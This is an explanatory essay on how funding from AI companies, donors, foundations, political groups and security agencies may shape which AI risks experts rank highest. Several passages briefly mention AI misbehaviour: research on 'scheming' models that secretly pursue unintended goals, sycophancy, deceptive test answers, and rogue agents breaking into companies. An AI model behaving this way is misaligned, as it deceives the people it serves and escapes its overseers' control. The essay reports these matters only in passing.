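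Both charges can be true, either of different companies or of the same company for different risks. A company might play down harms that could soon lead to lawsuits and play up harms that will never reach court. This combined version predicts that extinction will rank highest and the harms of ordinary use lowest, but a company full of people who sincerely fear extinction would produce the same ranking.

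The claim that companies play down risks would be weaker if a company described a harm its own product was causing in enough detail to help a plaintiff, or backed a binding rule that forced it to change its conduct. Anthropic's endorsement of California's SB 53 in 2025 is only partial evidence of this kind, because the law mostly requires things the company already did. It is clearer evidence against the claim that companies back regulation to burden small rivals, since the law covers developers of the most advanced models. The claim that companies play up catastrophe would be weaker if their warnings continued when they cost money, for example if a company shelved a profitable model, or if former employees who had sold their shares still ranked extinction as high as before.

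Private documents would be better evidence than any of this. Lawsuits in the 1990s revealed what tobacco companies had wanted from the research they funded, and showed that the companies had privately accepted that smoking causes cancer. An equivalent memo from an AI company might show executives privately dismissing extinction risk. The best-known emails released so far, from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, suggest instead that the concern was sincere. In May 2015, before OpenAI existed, Sam Altman wrote to Musk that he had considered whether humanity could be stopped from developing AI and thought it almost certainly couldn't. But Musk was a potential backer who had already warned about AI in public, so the email may have been a sales pitch.

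### Steering research towards technical fixes

A company can steer research without anyone lying, by funding people whose interests suit it, lending computers to the projects it likes, and hiring graduates before they start on anything else. The former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that companies can back people who already sincerely agree with them, so they don't need to buy anyone's opinion. That would be a selection effect followed by a composition effect, as with the heart drugs. The staffer also said that companies prefer to argue about technical details, where they have more data than anyone else. A British policy expert said that turning a political question into a technical one shuts out groups with a stake in it.

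Abdalla and Abdalla compare technology companies to cigarette makers. In 1954, as evidence linking smoking to lung cancer reached the public, tobacco companies promised in more than 400 newspapers to help safeguard public health, and they set up a body to fund independent research. By 1986 it boasted of having spent over $130 million and produced nearly 2,600 papers. Much of the research was sound, but most of it did not concern the health effects of tobacco. The people who controlled the money, usually lawyers, refused proposals that acknowledged smoking was dangerous. They instead paid for basic cancer biology and studies of other possible causes of lung cancer, such as keeping pet birds, so a scientist could do honest work with the money and still help the companies.

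Abdalla and Abdalla list several limits to their comparison of technology companies with tobacco companies. Most people think technology companies have done more good than harm, and the damage from an algorithm is harder to trace than a smoker's death. They don't allege intent, which nobody can prove without court documents. They also acknowledge that they chose tobacco partly because readers react badly to it.

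Their own data come from the websites and CVs of 267 computer science professors at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley. Of the 149 whose funding they could determine, 77 (52%) had received a grant or award from a large technology company. When they also counted student funding and past jobs, including internships, 125 of 148 (84%) had some financial tie. Among professors who had published at least one paper on AI ethics or fairness since 2015, 19 of 33 (58%) had received grants or awards, and 32 of 33 (97%) had some financial tie.

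The 97% is weaker evidence than it sounds, because it counts a summer internship the same as a million-dollar grant and leaves out 16 people whose ties were unknown. The 58% is the same as the share among AI professors in general (48 of 83), so these figures are not evidence that companies sought out ethicists in particular. We also can't use them to tell whether company money changes which risks people rank highest, because only one ethics researcher had no tie and could serve as a comparison.

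Grants are probably the smaller part of companies' influence. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) examined funding acknowledgements at ten leading AI conferences. About 10% of papers from 2018 to 2022 acknowledged industry money, while 51% acknowledged only public or nonprofit money. The true industry share is probably higher, since authors sometimes forget to mention funding and may not report free computing. Papers with industry money had a median of 86 citations, compared with 44 for other funded papers and 10 for unfunded ones. They also cited each other slightly more than expected, but papers with public or nonprofit funding did so to a greater degree, so this is weak evidence that industry-funded research is insular.

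Jobs and computers matter more. Brookings' *What should be done about the growing influence of industry* reports 2023 figures from Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson. Industry hired nearly 70% of new AI PhDs in 2020, up from 21% in 2004. Its share of papers at leading conferences, counting any paper with an industry co-author, rose from 22% in 2000 to 38% in 2020. It built 96% of the largest models in 2021, up from 11% in 2010. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026) attributes over 90% of notable models in 2025 to industry. An academic who wants to study the most capable systems therefore usually has to study a company's product, on the company's terms. Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson's own project at MIT takes grants from Microsoft, IBM and Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna.

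### What companies and universities publish

Strauss and colleagues compared the research topics of companies and universities. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from five companies and six American universities, covering January 2020 to March 2025, and used an OpenAI model to help pick out 1,178 about safety and reliability. The companies concentrated on testing models before release and on alignment, which means training a model to behave as its makers intend. University researchers did most of the work on bias.

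*Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) attributes this skew to the profit motive. Strauss and colleagues blame both commercial incentives and the philosophy of existential risk, which treats the model itself as the danger and also spread to research centres at Berkeley and Stanford. Their data can't show whether a company is avoiding awkward topics or its researchers think rogue AI is the bigger problem.

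They also searched titles and abstracts for eight areas where released systems can do serious harm, including medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. These areas made up 4% of the company papers and 6% of the university papers. Almost all of the gap comes from misinformation (8 company papers and 53 university papers) and medicine (9 and 53). Universities published a little over twice as many papers overall. The other six areas together made up about 3% of each group's papers. Relative to their total output, companies published about twice as much as universities on factual errors, presumably because customers notice those. The search terms did not cover job losses, market power or environmental cost, so the comparison doesn't test the part of the charge that critics care about most.

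A risk can also rank lower because outsiders lack the data to study it. Stanford HAI reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size and training time of several of their most resource-intensive models. Researchers outside the companies therefore have to estimate the carbon emissions from training such models. One estimate, for xAI's Grok 4, is 72,816 tons of carbon dioxide equivalent.

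The clearest evidence that company ties are associated with particular research topics comes from studies of social media. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) examined 295 papers in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. In 49% of them, at least one author had recently collaborated with, worked for or taken money from Meta, X, Google or Microsoft, but only 20% disclosed a tie anywhere in the paper. Ties were unusually common in research on how users share misinformation and scarce in research on the dynamics of the platforms themselves.

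That is what we would expect if companies preferred studies that blame users. Bak-Coleman and colleagues say they can't prove this, and three other topics showed no such pattern, including mental health, which a company that feared blame would presumably care about a great deal. A tenth of the authors received 79% of the company support, measured in years, which looks more like companies backing chosen people than changing the views of the whole field.

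### The companies' side

O'Donovan and colleagues recommend scepticism about people who assess a technology in which they have a financial stake. The companies can reply that those people also know the most about it, because they work with models before release and can see user conversations, incident reports and internal test results that outsiders can't. For example, an employee who ranks cyberattacks above misinformation may have watched an unreleased model break into a test network. Outsiders can fairly complain that secrecy prevents them from checking this, but the employee may still be right.

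Companies also publish findings that embarrass them. Anthropic has reported that people used its model Claude for recruitment fraud, malware and political bot networks, although such reports reflect worse on the criminals than on the company. Its research on sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, is better evidence because the fault is in the product itself. A 2018 study by Joy Buolamwini, an academic, and Timnit Gebru, then at Microsoft, is also better evidence because it found racial and gender bias in commercial facial recognition systems, including Microsoft's. Gebru later left Google in a dispute over another critical paper. According to Strauss and colleagues, companies devote 16% of their generative AI papers to safety and reliability, compared with 12% for universities.

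AI companies also pay for outside research. Abdalla and Abdalla note that Amazon and the US National Science Foundation sponsored a $20 million programme on fairness in AI. In 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI started a fund for independent safety research with more than $10 million, some of it from philanthropists. The fairness programme conflicts with the idea that companies only want to talk about extinction. But both programmes support technical work, on fairness metrics and model testing, so neither counts against the claim that companies steer research towards technical fixes. Grants to economists who study job losses would count against it, and Anthropic began to offer some in 2025. Funding for research on market power would be stronger evidence against it, because that research might support breaking up the company that paid for it.

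## The case that academics and advocates have incentives too

Researchers who take no money from effective altruists or AI companies still depend on universities for promotion, on foundations and governments for funding, and on editors for publication. So people accused of ranking extinction first because of who pays them often reply that the same suspicion should apply to experts who put present-day harms first, and to those who call AI risk overblown.

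This is an argument for consistency. It can't show that safety researchers are unbiased, because both sides could be biased. But anyone who accepts it can't consistently hold opponents' grants against them while ignoring the grants their allies receive.

### What universities reward

Academics advance by publishing, so they have reason to pick problems that yield a result before the grant runs out. A doctoral student can send hiring software thousands of CVs that differ only in the applicant's name, count the rejections and have a paper within months. Nobody can run a comparable test of whether AI will cause human extinction. Someone who spends ten years measuring discrimination may come to see it as the most important problem, partly because they know how to study it.

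But this incentive doesn't favour all present-day harms. Market power is also hard to measure, while a safety researcher can easily count how often a model gives deceptive answers in a test. If academics mostly focus on what they can measure, they should favour the measurable problems in both camps, which is not quite what their critics claim.

Prestige within a discipline matters too. Until recently most academics thought research on existential risk was "very fringe", David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, told Transformer. Naomi Saphra, a Harvard researcher who studies the inner workings of models, compared their suspicion to how people feel about someone trying to recruit them to a religion. A young computer scientist who ranked extinction first risked looking like a crank to those hiring. But Saphra now calls safety a "super, super hot topic", and applications to MATS, a training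 programme for safety researchers, rose about twentyfold in three years. If prestige drives rankings, academics should have ranked extinction higher over the same period. Such a shift would be only weak evidence that prestige was the cause, because AI systems also became far more capable in those years, which is a good reason to worry more.

Grants also steer academics in different directions. US federal agencies have shown little interest in funding alignment research, according to Transformer, so an academic who needed federal money had reason to propose something else. In Britain, as one reader of Transformer pointed out, the government's AI Security Institute made a big push to involve academics, with a £15 million grant programme that could pay for only half the projects it wanted to support. In a 2024 paper, Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe explained why language researchers were taking up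 mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what the parts of a neural network do: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza." These incentives drew academics towards a subject that safety donors like.

Academics also lack the computing power to train a leading model, which took more than 100,000 specialised chips in 2025, so they mostly test a company's finished product from outside, as any customer could. Outside testing suits research on bias and misinformation better than research on how a model acquires hidden goals during training. But academics who rely on companies for access, and often for grants, also have a reason not to embarrass them. Limited computing power would push present-day harms up an academic's ranking, while reliance on companies might push some of them down.

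### Foundations with priorities of their own

In October 2025 ten American foundations, including Ford, MacArthur and Omidyar Network, promised $500 million over five years to a joint programme called Humanity AI. Omidyar Network (2025), which co-chairs it with MacArthur, said the aim was to ensure that people and communities beyond Silicon Valley have a stake in AI's future. The Chronicle of Philanthropy (2025) described the foundations as trying to reduce developers' control over the technology. The MacArthur Foundation lists five areas for grants: democracy, education, humanities and culture, labour and the economy, and security. Its examples under "security" are driverless cars and automated credit decisions, and it does not list extinction.

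The programme's first pooled grants totalled $8 million and went to 12 organisations, according to the Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants*. Ten of the grants were for $500,000 each, including one to the AI Now Institute for policy research on AI's effects on labour, climate and government, and one to DAIR, Timnit Gebru's institute. The other $3 million pays for a project, led by the research group Data & Society, on how communities can have a say in how AI is built and used. MacArthur had already given AI Now $2 million from its own funds, according to Granted AI.

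Both institutes have criticised donors who worry about extinction. Gebru co-wrote the TESCREAL paper. The AI Now Institute argues that philanthropic and government interest in existential risk ended up strengthening governments' ties to the technology industry, because most of the resulting safety work was voluntary and led by companies. A defender of AI safety could point out that these critics also depend on grants from foundations that share their priorities. The pooled grant didn't cause Gebru's opinion, since the TESCREAL paper came out in 2024, before Humanity AI existed. But the grant helps her institute keep operating, which is the composition effect that critics attribute to safety donors.

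Humanity AI's next round of grants covers narrower topics. In September 2026 it invited American nonprofits to apply for $10 million for work on education, on labour and the economy, or on the humanities, arts and culture (Humanity AI, 2026). The *Open Call for Proposals* asks for projects in which workers, artists, students and educators set the agenda, and seeks applicants who have never seen themselves as having a role in shaping AI. A team that studies how AI agents escape control would have nothing to apply for, just as an essay on hiring discrimination could not have won Open Philanthropy's contest. The call may also bring in people who would not otherwise have worked on AI. Presumably most of them will care more about schools and jobs than about AI escaping control, and a survey of AI experts in 2030 might include some of them.

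The ten foundations' $500 million over five years averages $100 million a year, less than a third of what Coefficient Giving committed to AI safety in 2025. The comparison is rough because the foundations also make grants outside the programme, and they might have spent some of the $500 million on these subjects anyway. Researchers also benefit from having several funders, since someone Ford turns down can try Mozilla or Omidyar, although a pooled fund with agreed priorities reduces that advantage.

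### Political money against regulation

People who call AI risk overblown have wealthier allies. The biggest is Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on American elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. It wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, are also among its largest donors. The network moved more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, which a watchdog says breaks disclosure rules, according to *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), a summary of reporting by The Intercept.

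The rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards, but much of its money also comes from the industry. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave it $1 million, as Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*. Anthropic has also given millions to an associated nonprofit, on the condition that none of it goes to elections. One therefore can't infer much about someone's view of regulation from their industry funding without knowing which company provided it.

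These committees have a limited connection to expert opinion. They pay for advertisements rather than research. They may scare a legislator away from an AI bill, but they don't employ the computer scientists who think extinction is unlikely.

More than 80 influencers on X have probably taken money to promote articles that mostly favour the AI industry, including attacks on "AI doomers", according to Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*. Most of the posts did not disclose the payment. One that did disclose it mentioned Build American AI, a nonprofit that Obsolete describes as Leading the Future's sister organisation. In April 2026 The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that safety groups were also trying to sign up science educators and people who already post about AI, and had approached the hosts of Veritasium, a popular science channel on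 YouTube.

### Who attacks the safety advocates

On 8 September 2026, Anthropic employee Jacob Coxon resigned with a public warning about AI that drew 173 million views on X. A wave of attacks on safety advocates followed, many alleging that rich donors had paid for the alarm. Tyler Johnston, who runs the Midas Project, an industry watchdog, tried to find out where the attacks came from. For *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Model Republic, 2026), Johnston used keyword searches and AI tools to collect more than 10,000 posts and identify dozens of accounts that promoted this story. Johnston sorted the posts into nine lines of attack. Some called effective altruism a "doomer cult" or tied AI safety to the "woke left". Others attacked METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, or argued that existing liability law makes new regulation unnecessary.

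All nine had been around for a long time and spiked just after the resignation. Johnston attributes much of the volume to an overlapping network of accounts tied to the White House, the AI industry and its political operatives, among them Leading the Future and Andreessen and Horowitz's investment firm. Johnston also admits that some of the heaviest posters have no known industry ties, including Brian Roemmele and Mike Adams, who calls himself the "Health Ranger". A few critics were on the left, such as Jim Stewartson, who dismisses safety fears as industry hype.

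The analysis is decent evidence that people with a stake in avoiding regulation amplified the attacks, but much weaker evidence about sceptics in general. Johnston looked for accounts that attack safety advocates, so a professor who argues in a journal that extinction is unlikely would probably not have turned up. The simultaneous spikes don't establish coordination, because the resignation gave everybody something to react to in the same week. AI tools can also mistake a sarcastic or quoted remark for an attack, so the counts are best treated as approximate.

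Johnston is also an advocate, and advocates have to show their donors results. An early fundraising appeal for the Midas Project on Manifund, a site for charitable projects, listed a campaign against an AI coding start-up and a petition about OpenAI among the project's achievements. A watchdog that found nothing wrong with the industry would struggle to write such an appeal. This incentive is a reason to check the work of Johnston, who concedes that the safety groups are well funded and deserve scepticism too.

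### Are the sides too unequal to compare?

Critics of the industry often answer the symmetry argument by saying that the industry has more power. An article in Compact mocks the industry's fear of a "vast force" against AI, saying that this force is mainly parents, state lawmakers and child safety advocates. Technology companies with major AI operations spent over $100 million on federal lobbying in 2025, according to *The Influence Machine*, though some of that money presumably went to lobbying on taxes and competition law.

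In the super PACs' biggest fight of 2026, however, the supporters of regulation spent more. Stan reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a congressional candidate who co-authored New York's RAISE Act, while Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. Hashim and Irwin report that Brockman later pulled a $25 million donation to Leading the Future after a backlash from OpenAI staff.

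Some of the inequality has nothing to do with money, since no foundation can match the influence of the White House. During the September backlash, the White House reposted a Pentagon account's message that America wants "Americanism, not effective altruism", and President Trump called fears of an AI takeover a hoax.

The total wealth of an expert's allies matters a great deal for which laws pass, but it matters less for whether the expert is biased. That depends on how much of the expert's living comes from one source. Losing $500,000 would barely affect OpenAI but might force a small institute to close.

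### Insularity as an incentive

Approval is also a reward, and people get it most easily from those who already agree with them. Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, describes a tight network, concentrated in London and the San Francisco Bay Area, in which safety researchers can win grants and publish without convincing outsiders. The AI Alignment Forum, a more selective offshoot of LessWrong, admits people only after existing members trust them, even if they work on alignment for a living. When Krueger asked researchers outside universities why they didn't publish in the usual academic venues, one common answer was that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them.

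A mistake that everyone in such a network shares can last a long time. Transformer cites a paper that compares research on "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues goals its makers did not intend, to attempts fifty years ago to teach apes language, when hopeful scientists read too much into what the animals did. Worried scientists might do the same with a chatbot. That would push rogue AI up the rankings even without pressure from donors.

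Some of Transformer's readers objected that most MATS scholars publish at mainstream conferences, and one doubted that academia would do better in a fair comparison. Citation data give them some support. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) found that most papers in AI ethics and in AI safety never cite the other field, including 75% of ethics papers. Among ethics papers that mention safety, 5.5% confront it directly, compared with 0.9% of safety papers that mention ethics. Peer review doesn't do much to correct this insularity if the reviewers come from the author's own field.

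The symmetry argument therefore works well for insularity and for foundations. Humanity AI and Coefficient Giving both choose subjects in advance and then pay people who already care about them, so anyone who thinks Coefficient has skewed the field should expect a smaller effect in the same way from Humanity AI. The argument works less well for academics. Tenured professors keep the same salary whichever risk they rank first, and younger researchers give up a lot of money by staying at a university, since the average doctoral stipend in computer science is about a fifth of the median technical salary at OpenAI. The argument works worst for the super PACs, because showing that their money has distorted expert rankings would require finding researchers, not just paid influencers, who took it.

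## The case that national-security funding turns AI risk into a race with rivals

The US military was paying for AI research decades before today's foundations and AI companies existed. Critics say that defence and security sponsors reward experts who see AI risk as falling behind a rival state or as weapons in the wrong hands. Discrimination and job losses then rank lower without anyone having to argue that they are unimportant, because they fall outside these sponsors' missions.

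Falling behind China is an unusual AI risk because reducing other risks can make it worse. Testing models for bias doesn't stop a government from also testing whether they help with bioweapons. But if the worst danger is that China gets ahead, any safeguard that slows American companies adds to that danger. The investor Marc Andreessen has called Chinese dominance the greatest single risk of AI. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, his firm paid in 2024 for a website warning that a Californian bill on safety testing would "let China take the lead on AI".

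### What military grants ask for

Widder, Gururaja and Suchman (2024), in *Basic Research, Lethal Effects*, studied how the US Department of Defense words its calls for research proposals. They downloaded 46,175 funding calls from a government database and narrowed them to 7,187 Defense Department documents from 2007 to 2023. They used search software and a model that sorts passages by topic to help choose which to read closely.

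Academics who take military money often distinguish basic research, done without a particular use in mind, from work on weapons. Widder and colleagues found that calls for basic research steer applicants towards military aims anyway. The 2024 call for one fellowship invites "blue sky" research but requires it to relate to long-term national security needs. In 2016, the fellowship's neuroscience topic included brain-machine interfaces to help people recover from traumatic brain injuries, but later versions called for interfaces that connect soldiers with AI systems. An Army call addressed to historically Black colleges suggests that laser sensing could help artillery find targets.

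The calls also have a standard way of handling AI's faults, which Widder and colleagues call the "one small problem" caveat. The writer praises a technique, admits that it fails in realistic conditions and offers money to fix it. In 2018, one call described the "crippling fragility" of deep learning, the method behind today's AI, and several barred applicants from using it. A 2020 call acknowledged that tiny disturbances could still defeat deep learning, but promoted it anyway. Calls that follow this pattern treat faults as a reason to fund more AI research and hardly ever as a reason to keep AI out of weapons. Another 2020 call, for social scientists, described a worldwide race to develop AI "regardless of whether possessing AI capabilities equates with power".

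This is good evidence of what the sponsor wants and much weaker evidence of what researchers believe. Widder and colleagues read calls for proposals, so they can't tell which proposals won funding. They present their reading as indicative, attribute no intentions to anyone, and did not ask grant-holders to rank AI risks. They also think that academics and the funder influence each other, since the calls took up new techniques shortly after academics did. Gururaja takes military money for other work and still co-wrote the paper, so funding doesn't always produce agreement with the funder. But Carnegie Mellon University gets 42% of its research funding from the Defense Department, and it could not easily replace that money if its computer scientists decided that the military's own use of AI was the top risk.

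### How the race reached Washington

In 2017 China's government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. The next year Congress created the National Security Commission on AI, chaired by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive. In its 2021 report the commission warned that China's progress should concern all Americans. It recommended a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI, closer ties with commercial suppliers and tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment. The commission also addressed other harms in a chapter on privacy and civil rights. Schmidt then set up a private successor, the Special Competitive Studies Project.

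Transformer reports that some of the people involved went into government. Jason Matheny researched existential risk at Oxford, became the founding director of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, served on the commission and later led RAND. Tarun Chhabra and Ben Buchanan went from CSET to the White House as technology advisers. In October 2022 the Biden administration cut off much of China's access to advanced chips, and WIRED traced the key work on that policy to a handful of people with CSET ties.

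Open Philanthropy funded both CSET and RAND, so the donors accused of inflating extinction risk also paid for some of the research that critics say exaggerates the race. The two concerns can support the same policy. If the first country to build AGI would gain lasting dominance, someone who fears extinction might support export controls to slow the race, while a general might support the same controls to help win it. RAND receives both philanthropic grants and government contracts, so it doesn't fit neatly into either affiliation.

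The direction of influence is also unclear. The Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, and some of the loudest calls for more spending came from companies that sell to it. Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI, told a congressional subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. Scale had a $249 million defence deal from 2022. In January 2025 Wang bought a full-page newspaper advertisement telling President Trump that America must win "the AI War". Suppliers here seem to have been persuading the government at least as much as the government was persuading experts, although Transformer accepts that some suppliers believe what they say.

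The experts these organisations support do not all agree about China either. Helen Toner, then at CSET, argued with two co-authors in 2023 that Americans were overrating China's progress in AI. Transformer, which depends on the same foundation as CSET, makes a similar case, pointing out that the Chinese government's main AI strategy aims to spread AI through the economy and never mentions AGI.

### Two institutes with new names

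Government AI institutes are a better test than think tanks because they publish their remits and their sponsors can change those remits quickly. Britain and the United States both changed their institutes' remits in 2025.

Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) listed four areas for early testing: dangerous uses such as cybercrime and weapons, effects on society, the strength of a system's safeguards, and loss of control. Effects on society included biased outputs, systemic discrimination and harm to privacy. The department expected the list to grow.

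The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute at a security conference in Munich on 14 February 2025. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* announced a new team on criminal misuse and a partnership with the Ministry of Defence's laboratory, and said the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Kyle said in the same press release that the institute's work wouldn't change, and ten days later he told Parliament that the new name reflected priorities its staff had "always focused on" (Hansard, 2025). Both statements are hard to reconcile with the 2023 paper, which included bias in one of its four areas.

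In a letter to a parliamentary committee, Kyle (2025) explained that other parts of the department were dealing with bias, for instance through a competition for ways to reduce discrimination. He also gave an evidence-based reason, a clear rise over 18 months in the capabilities most relevant to national security, and warned that future risks might come from the models themselves as well as from criminals. The AI Security Institute has kept working on risks from models, and the research areas it now lists include alignment, control, AI systems that copy themselves, and AI's influence on people's opinions. Discrimination was conspicuously lost from the agenda, but the change of name did not reduce it to weapons and crime.

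The American institute was already close to the security agencies before its sponsor renamed it. In a June 2024 presentation published by NIST (2024), the standards agency that houses the institute, its director described its "initial focus" as capabilities that could threaten national security. The US Department of Commerce announced that the institute, still under its old name, had formed a taskforce with the Defense Department and the National Security Agency. But the institute's work also dealt with fairness to some extent. In early 2025 NIST told the institute's partner scientists to remove "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from their objectives, according to Biometric Update's *As Trump’s AI deregulation, job cuts sink in, industry gets spooked*.

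In June 2025 the US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) told the center to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It also told the center to assess rival countries' AI systems and the state of international competition, and to help secure American dominance of AI standards. That last task makes it part of a testing body's job to keep the US from losing the race, and the UK AI Security Institute's remit has no equivalent.

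Security sponsors don't deserve all the blame for the American changes. In its AI plan of July 2025, titled "Winning the Race", the White House ordered NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guidance on AI risk. *The AI Race Isn’t Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) connects those deletions to the idea of a race with China. But Brookings' *Trump’s executive orders politicize AI* recounts that President Trump introduced the policy by promising to get rid of "woke", and a president with that aim would probably have made the same cuts if China had no AI industry. Lutnick even complained that earlier officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. The British case is stronger evidence for the critics, because a centre-left government with no campaign against diversity still dropped the topic of bias when it adopted the language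 of security.

There is no evidence that staff at either country's institute changed their minds. If Kyle was right that the British staff had always put security first, the new name describes their existing priorities, but if the 2023 paper described those priorities correctly, a minister removed one. Nobody seems to have asked the staff to rank the risks before and after the changes. The work they could do at the institute did change, and over time that may also change who applies to work there, which would be a selection effect. Outsiders may find it harder to follow the American staff in future, because by November 2026 they were reporting to the White House and had stopped publishing their research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

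### What security specialists know

People who work in security can reply that the rivalry exists whether or not anyone pays them to study it. *Mobilizing for Techno-Economic War, Part 2* (2026), from the Washington technology-policy think tank ITIF, describes competition in advanced industries as mostly win-lose, so that Chinese gains mean American losses. David Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, cites an estimate that the Chinese company Huawei will produce only 1% to 2% as much advanced AI computing capacity as the United States in 2026. He concludes that the lead will last only if American and allied policy protects it, though the same estimate could reassure someone who fears that America is about to lose. Readers can check this argument about chips without knowing who paid for it.

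Their case on misuse is stronger because it rests on knowledge that other experts lack. Judging whether a chatbot's instructions for a nerve agent would work requires knowing how to make a nerve agent. The British government gave this as a reason for having an institute, arguing in 2023 that only governments could test for threats to national security because the tests require very sensitive information. A security agency that ranks misuse first may simply be ranking what it understands. It would be sensible for the agency to test for weapons and another body to test for bias, provided that the other body exists and has funding. But readers would be misled if they took a specialist agency's list as a ranking of all AI risks.

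Events have also helped their case. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House finalised voluntary tests of AI models' hacking abilities in August 2026, weeks after rogue agents had broken into companies. People who fear loss of control had been warning about such break-ins, so a test of hacking skill is useful to both camps. Commercial interests are still present, though. Scale AI, which had urged Trump to win the AI war, has helped the government decide how to measure AI risk through a partnership with the American centre. The partnership produced its first benchmark, on chemistry risks, in October, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

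### Losing the race, or running it

AI researchers in general share the concern about misuse far more than the concern about rivals. In the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, malicious use was the most common main worry, at 10.6%, while 0.2% named geopolitics. Worrying about malicious use does not necessarily mean supporting the security agenda, since one respondent's examples of bad actors included armed forces.

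Experts in the 2026 Delphi study rated "competitive dynamics" joint highest for severity, at 3.49 out of 5. Saeri and colleagues defined that risk as companies or states racing for advantage and releasing unsafe systems as a result. A high score therefore reflects concern about the race itself, which would be dangerous even if one's own side won, rather than fear of losing to a rival.

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, were early to warn about this. They argued that a real race rewards developers who cut corners on safety and makes conflict more likely, and that talking as if there were a race can help start one. They asked what researchers could do to prevent this, and suggested describing AI development in ways that encourage cooperation. They have affiliations too, and at the time Ó hÉigeartaigh worked at a Cambridge centre for the study of existential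 risk that Jaan Tallinn had co-founded. Someone from that background might be expected to worry more about a reckless race than about losing one.

A formal model gives their warning some support. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, examines when a state would deploy a risky technology before learning to make it safe. If the rivals are moderately hostile, or the weaker one is far behind, the weaker one holds back unless it catches up. If they are very hostile and nearly level, the weaker one deploys the technology before it is safe, gambling for the lead. Rhetoric that makes two close rivals more hostile could therefore turn a safe competition into a dangerous one. In the hostile case, the shared danger falls if the weaker state catches up, which is an uncomfortable result for people who want to stay narrowly ahead.

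Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the assumptions behind the case for racing to artificial superintelligence are reasons not to race. Supporters of racing assume that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and that states act rationally to survive. But a rational state that expected to lose such a race would have strong reason to sabotage or attack the leader first, and the larger the expected advantage, the greater the danger to a state that is seen to be ahead. This argument has little force against those, like ITIF, who are concerned with ordinary industrial strength rather than a decisive military advantage.

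Several security specialists agree with these critics. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, argued in *Killer Apps* (2019), published by the defence think tank CNAS, that the real danger for each country is that it will rush out unsafe systems because it believes it is in a race, not that it will fall behind. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers from Perry World House, a University of Pennsylvania policy centre, Miles Brundage warned that unbridled competition invites disaster, while Sarah Kreps was more worried about the long, ambiguous period before AGI arrives. These few prominent experts are not a representative sample, but they suggest that working in security makes an expert likely to write about states and weapons without determining whether that expert fears losing the race or the race itself.

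## The case that beliefs come first and arguments stand on their merits

When someone brings up their funding, people on every side tend to reply that they held their views before anyone paid them, and that critics should answer their arguments anyway. These defences are separate, because a researcher could be right or wrong about AI whether they have worried about it since school or took up the worry to please a donor.

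### Careers that started with a conviction

Geoffrey Hinton, for example, concluded that AI was dangerous even though he was paid by Google, a company with a great deal to gain from it. Google bought a company he had started with two students for about $44 million, and he then worked at Google part-time for ten years, according to The Milsource's *Why did Geoffrey Hinton, aka the “Godfather of AI,” leave Google?* (2023). When he resigned to speak freely, he also said that Google had "acted very responsibly", as DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023) reports.

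But Hinton already worked at Google when he formed that conviction, so he didn't choose his employer to match it. Inquirer's *Google AI pioneer says he quit to speak freely about technology’s ‘dangers’* (2023) recounts that he quit after realising that computers could become smarter than people far sooner than he had expected.

Other careers better support the claim that beliefs come first. Shane Legg discussed the dangers of superintelligent machines in his 2008 doctoral thesis, two years before he co-founded DeepMind. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, warned in 1960 that a machine might pursue a badly specified goal too fast for its makers to intervene, and no foundation was paying for such warnings then. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to work on AI risk full time, helped found an institute in 2000 to hasten superintelligence, then changed its purpose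 after deciding that superintelligence would probably be dangerous.

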